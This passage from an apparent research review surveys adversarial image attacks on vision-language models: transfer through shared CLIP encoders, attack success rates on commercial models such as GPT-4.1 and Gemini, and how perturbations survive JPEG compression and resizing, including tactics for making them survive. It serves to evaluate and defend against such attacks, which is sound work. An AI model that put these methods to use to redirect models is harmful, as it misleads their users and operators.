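This matters for *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, which measured squared distances between image vectors and ran its attack for only 50 steps. Its budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 correspond to about 13/255, 26/255 and 51/255. At 0.05, the untargeted attack changed the meaning of the description in at least 93% of cases on each of the four models tested, as judged by a language model.

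The targeted attack had to make the model describe a second, randomly chosen picture. With a budget of 0.05, it succeeded in 41.15% of cases on Granite-Vision, 26.4% on FastVLM, 9.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2.0% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the budget raised the rate for Qwen2.5-VL to 25.0% but did not help against Phi-3.5-Vision. The paper calls Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust, but a weak search could also explain its low rates. The stronger attack by Zhang and colleagues, which also aligned image vectors, met a strict standard in 33.0% of cases on Qwen2.5-VL with a budget of only 4/255.

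### When two models share an encoder

An attacker who lacks the target model may have another one built on the same encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this at 4/255 by altering COCO images to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions, then giving those images to LLaVA. The two models have different language models and connecting modules, but both used the original CLIP encoder. LLaVA's score fell from 115.5 to 25.5. Images computed on LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3.

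The attack carried over because much of the damage happens in the encoder. If a change to an image makes CLIP produce the wrong vectors, every model that uses those vectors gets bad input. When Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with a hardened one, the same images had almost no effect. The table compares this test with an attack computed directly on each version of LLaVA, also at 4/255.

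| LLaVA's encoder | Clean COCO score | Images computed on OpenFlamingo with original CLIP | Images computed on this version of LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 | 102.5 | 30.3 |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 115.9 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 93.5 | 35.3 |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 108.8 | 40.9 |

(Some transfer scores exceed the clean scores because Schlarmann and colleagues measured the clean scores on the full dataset and the others on 500 images.)

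FARE-2's score of 115.9 shows that it resists changes designed for the original CLIP. But an attacker with FARE-2's weights found enough harmful changes within the same budget to lower the score to 31.0. Among the hardened encoders, the transfer scores follow the same order as the clean scores, with FARE-2 first. Under the direct attack, FARE-4 comes first and FARE-2 third. The transfer test at 4/255 is therefore weak evidence of which hardened encoder is more robust.

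Even without FARE's weights, an attacker can do better by computing the images on a different encoder. In tests by Mei and colleagues at 8/255, images computed on the original CLIP left LLaVA with FARE-4 at 100.4, close to its clean score of 102.4, but images computed on TeCoA-4 lowered it to 25.1. That is below the 48.6 they got with images computed on FARE-4 itself, so their direct search must have missed many harmful images. The TeCoA-4 images also lowered the score of LLaVA with the original CLIP to 22.1.

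Mei and colleagues suggest that a hardened encoder ignores fine, superficial patterns, which forces an attacker's search towards changes that distort an image's vectors more deeply and are more likely to work on other encoders. A developer who publishes a hardened encoder may therefore give attackers a better starting point. These transfer results are for 8/255, so they don't show how well adversarial images made using TeCoA would work against FARE at 4/255.

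Models with less closely related encoders were harder to attack, even at 16/255. Images computed on FARE-4 lowered MiniGPT-4's caption score from 96.7 to 8.9, but lowered mPLUG-Owl2's only from 132.3 to 88.0 and Qwen-VL's from 138.5 to 101.4. Images computed on the original CLIP lowered all three scores much less.

Shared encoders also affect results that researchers describe as black-box. Yang and colleagues altered images so that a model would perform a different task from the one the user requested. Their attacker knew the original image and the user's prompt but had no access to the target model. At 16/255, the attack succeeded in 66.36% of cases on average across six open models and three datasets.

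That average hides a large difference between the models. On Qwen2.5-VL, the success rates on the three datasets were 12.75%, 20.59% and 29.41%, while the average across the other five models was about 75%. Those five use the vision encoder of the BLIP-2 family, as do the models on which Yang and colleagues computed the attacks against them. They computed the attacks against Qwen2.5-VL on an older Qwen model. The shared encoder does not fully explain the results, since one version of MiniGPT-4 resisted most attacks on two of the datasets. Still, an attacker who faces an unfamiliar encoder should not expect a success rate near 66%.

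Two other choices make this average hard to compare with other results at 16/255. Yang and colleagues report results from the source model that worked best for each target, which a real attacker would have to find by trial and error. Their method also moves part of the budget from unimportant regions to important ones, so some colour values can change by more than 16/255, although the average limit stays the same.

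### Closed commercial models

For closed models, attackers usually compute the change to an image on several public encoders at once, hoping that a change that misleads all of them will also mislead the target. Kwak and colleagues tested this approach on five commercial models in 2026, using three CLIP encoders, 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. For each image, the attacker tried to make the model produce a description that matched an unrelated caption.

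Their own attack, SAGA, uses an open vision-language model to find the regions that matter most and alters them in a planned order. They compared it with two attacks from 2025, M-Attack (Li, Zhao and colleagues, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*) and FOA-Attack (Jia, Gao and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*). A language model rated the similarity between each description and the target caption from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a success.

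| Target model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 62% | 68% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 44% | 45% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35% | 36% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 25% | 35% |

These rates show that an attacker can often redirect a commercial model without its weights. They are also far below the success rate of over 90% that Li and colleagues give in their subtitle for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The two sets of figures do not contradict each other, because Kwak and colleagues tested other models with their own images and target captions, but a success rate against one commercial model is a poor guide to the rate against another.

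An attack can change an image a lot and still fail. X-Transfer's average distortion was too large for a budget of 16/255, but the attack succeeded in at most 1% of cases on these five models.

The rates also depend heavily on the threshold. Under the judge's instructions, a rating between 0.5 and 0.7 means that the descriptions share the same subject but details are missing or the perspective differs. A rating above 0.8 requires closely related descriptions. The table shows SAGA's success rates under four thresholds.

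| Target model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 76% | 59% | 45% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 52% | 37% | 19% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 42% | 29% | 15% |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same altered images succeed in nearly three-quarters of cases or in fewer than one-fifth, depending on how success is defined. The higher figure may be more relevant to an attacker who wants the model to mention a particular object, and the lower one to an attacker who needs it to describe a specific scene. Neither figure is comparable with the results of the exact-sentence attacks on OpenFlamingo, where one missing word counted as a failure.

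At least one of the published comparisons contains an error. For M-Attack on GPT-5 mini, Kwak and colleagues report a success rate of 24% when success means a rating above 0.3, but 35% when it means a rating above 0.5. This is impossible, because every rating above 0.5 is also above 0.3. The FOA-Attack figures for that model, 34% and 36%, have the same problem. SAGA's lead on GPT-5 mini is therefore uncertain, although the figures for the other models in the table do fall as the threshold rises.

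An attack's success at 16/255 does not establish the smallest budget that would work. Mei and colleagues report that attacks designed for closed models often perform poorly when the changes are very small, and they include FOA-Attack at 4/255 in their comparison. This finding supports using larger budgets for current transfer attacks, but it does not show that closed models are robust at 4/255.

### Compression, resizing and screenshots

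An altered picture may pass through a website, a messaging app or a browser before it reaches the model. Each can change colour values by as much as the attacker did, especially if the attacker changed them by only 1/255.

JPEG compression cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It describes each block with 64 numbers, each giving the strength of one wave pattern, from broad to fine. It then divides each number by a fixed step and rounds the result. At quality 75, a common default, the steps for brightness range from 5 to 61 and are generally largest for the fine patterns.

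Suppose an attacker moves every pixel of a grey picture up or down at random by one level. Each of the 64 numbers then typically changes by about 1, or by about 4 if the pixels move by four levels. In a smooth area, most of the numbers start near zero, and rounding returns them to zero unless they change by more than half a step, which is at least 2.5. This removes almost all of the one-level pattern but leaves some of the broader parts of the four-level pattern. In a textured area, a number may already be close to a rounding boundary, so even a small change can move it by a whole step.

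Broad changes survive JPEG compression better than fine ones. Brightening an entire block by one level changes the coefficient for its average brightness by 8, which is exactly one quantisation step at quality 75. An attacker who expects compression can favour such changes. Yang and colleagues did something similar by penalising fine detail in the perturbation, which they computed over scaled, rotated, brightened, blurred and noisy copies of the image.

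Resizing works in much the same way. If software halves the width and height of a picture by averaging groups of four pixels, random changes of one level up or down cancel completely in three-eighths of the groups. Most of the other groups change by half a level, which the software then rounds up or down. If each pixel changes by four levels instead, most of the groups that don't cancel change by two levels, which rounding does not remove. When all four pixels change in the same direction, the average changes by the full amount.

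A screenshot can preserve every colour value if the screen shows the image at its original size, the system does not adjust the colours, and the software saves the screenshot losslessly. If the browser scales the image first, the attacker faces the resizing problem again. The attacks on web agents described earlier used budgets of 8/255 or more.

Kwak and colleagues measured how well attacks at 16/255 work after the finished images are compressed or blurred. They tested the images on Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They also tested versions of the attacks that accounted for random transformations during the search. The table gives success rates averaged over the four models.

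| Attack | Original file | After JPEG | After blur | Prepared for transformations, after JPEG | Prepared for transformations, after blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 39% | 38% | 35% | 38% | 35% |
| FOA-Attack | 40% | 40% | 36% | 46% | 46% |
| SAGA | 50% | 45% | 41% | 53% | 51% |

At this budget, compression hardly reduced the success of the two older attacks, and SAGA kept about nine-tenths of its success rate. Preparing SAGA's images for transformations more than made up for the loss. These rates do not carry over to 1/255 or 4/255, where the changes are smaller relative to JPEG's rounding steps. Zhang and colleagues tested such small budgets only without compression, so their results do not show how often attacks at those budgets survive it.

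### Whether small-budget tests describe real attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that most work on defences studied abstract games unconnected to any specific security problem. For example, a user who wants forbidden output has no reason to stay within 4/255 of a particular photograph.

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) used case studies from industry to argue that actual attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine-learning systems. They wanted threat models to take the attacker's costs into account. On this view, a defender who trains a model to resist changes of 4/255 may be preparing for an attack that nobody would choose.

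The argument that attacks require too much computation has become weaker for models with public encoders. VEAttack needed about 52 minutes on a single graphics card for 500 COCO images, or roughly six seconds per image. The attacker needs only enough hardware to backpropagate through the encoder, which holds 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four models tested in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. The paper points out that the weights of many competitive models are public, although Fox and colleagues note that closed models lead the main rankings.

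Simpler attacks sometimes work worse. Yang and colleagues compared their attack with one that wrote an instruction into the picture as text. The text attack succeeded in only 1.58% of cases on average, even though the user's prompt asked the model to describe any text in the image. The test covered mostly older open models and text that changed the picture very little. Larger text, or a model that reads text better, could produce a different result.

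Another argument for worst-case tests is that they remain valid when attacks improve. At the same budget, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 36% with M-Attack to 52% with SAGA. A developer who had relied on the first figure would have underestimated the risk. A white-box test removes one source of false confidence, because an attacker who chooses a better public encoder gains no information that the tester lacked.

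Secrecy offers some protection, as the results for question answering and for unfamiliar encoders show, but this protection is fragile. A developer who builds on a public encoder has already revealed the part that matters most for spoiling captions, and leaked weights would remove the remaining protection. Attackers also succeeded against closed models at 16/255 without knowing anything about their encoders.

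The critics' objection is strongest when the attacker is a malicious user. A third party has more reason to keep the changes small, and the value of small-budget tests for that case depends on the target. If the target uses the original CLIP, white-box tests at 2/255 and 4/255 use an attack that the third party could largely reproduce from public files. If the target is a closed model with an unknown encoder, the same tests are better evidence of possible weaknesses than of what an outsider can currently do.

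All the success rates in this section come from researchers' own experiments. None of these studies documents a criminal using a small image perturbation against a deployed vision-language model. That fits the claim that real attackers prefer other methods, but it is weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because a victim who sees an ordinary photograph and a fluent wrong answer would probably blame the model.
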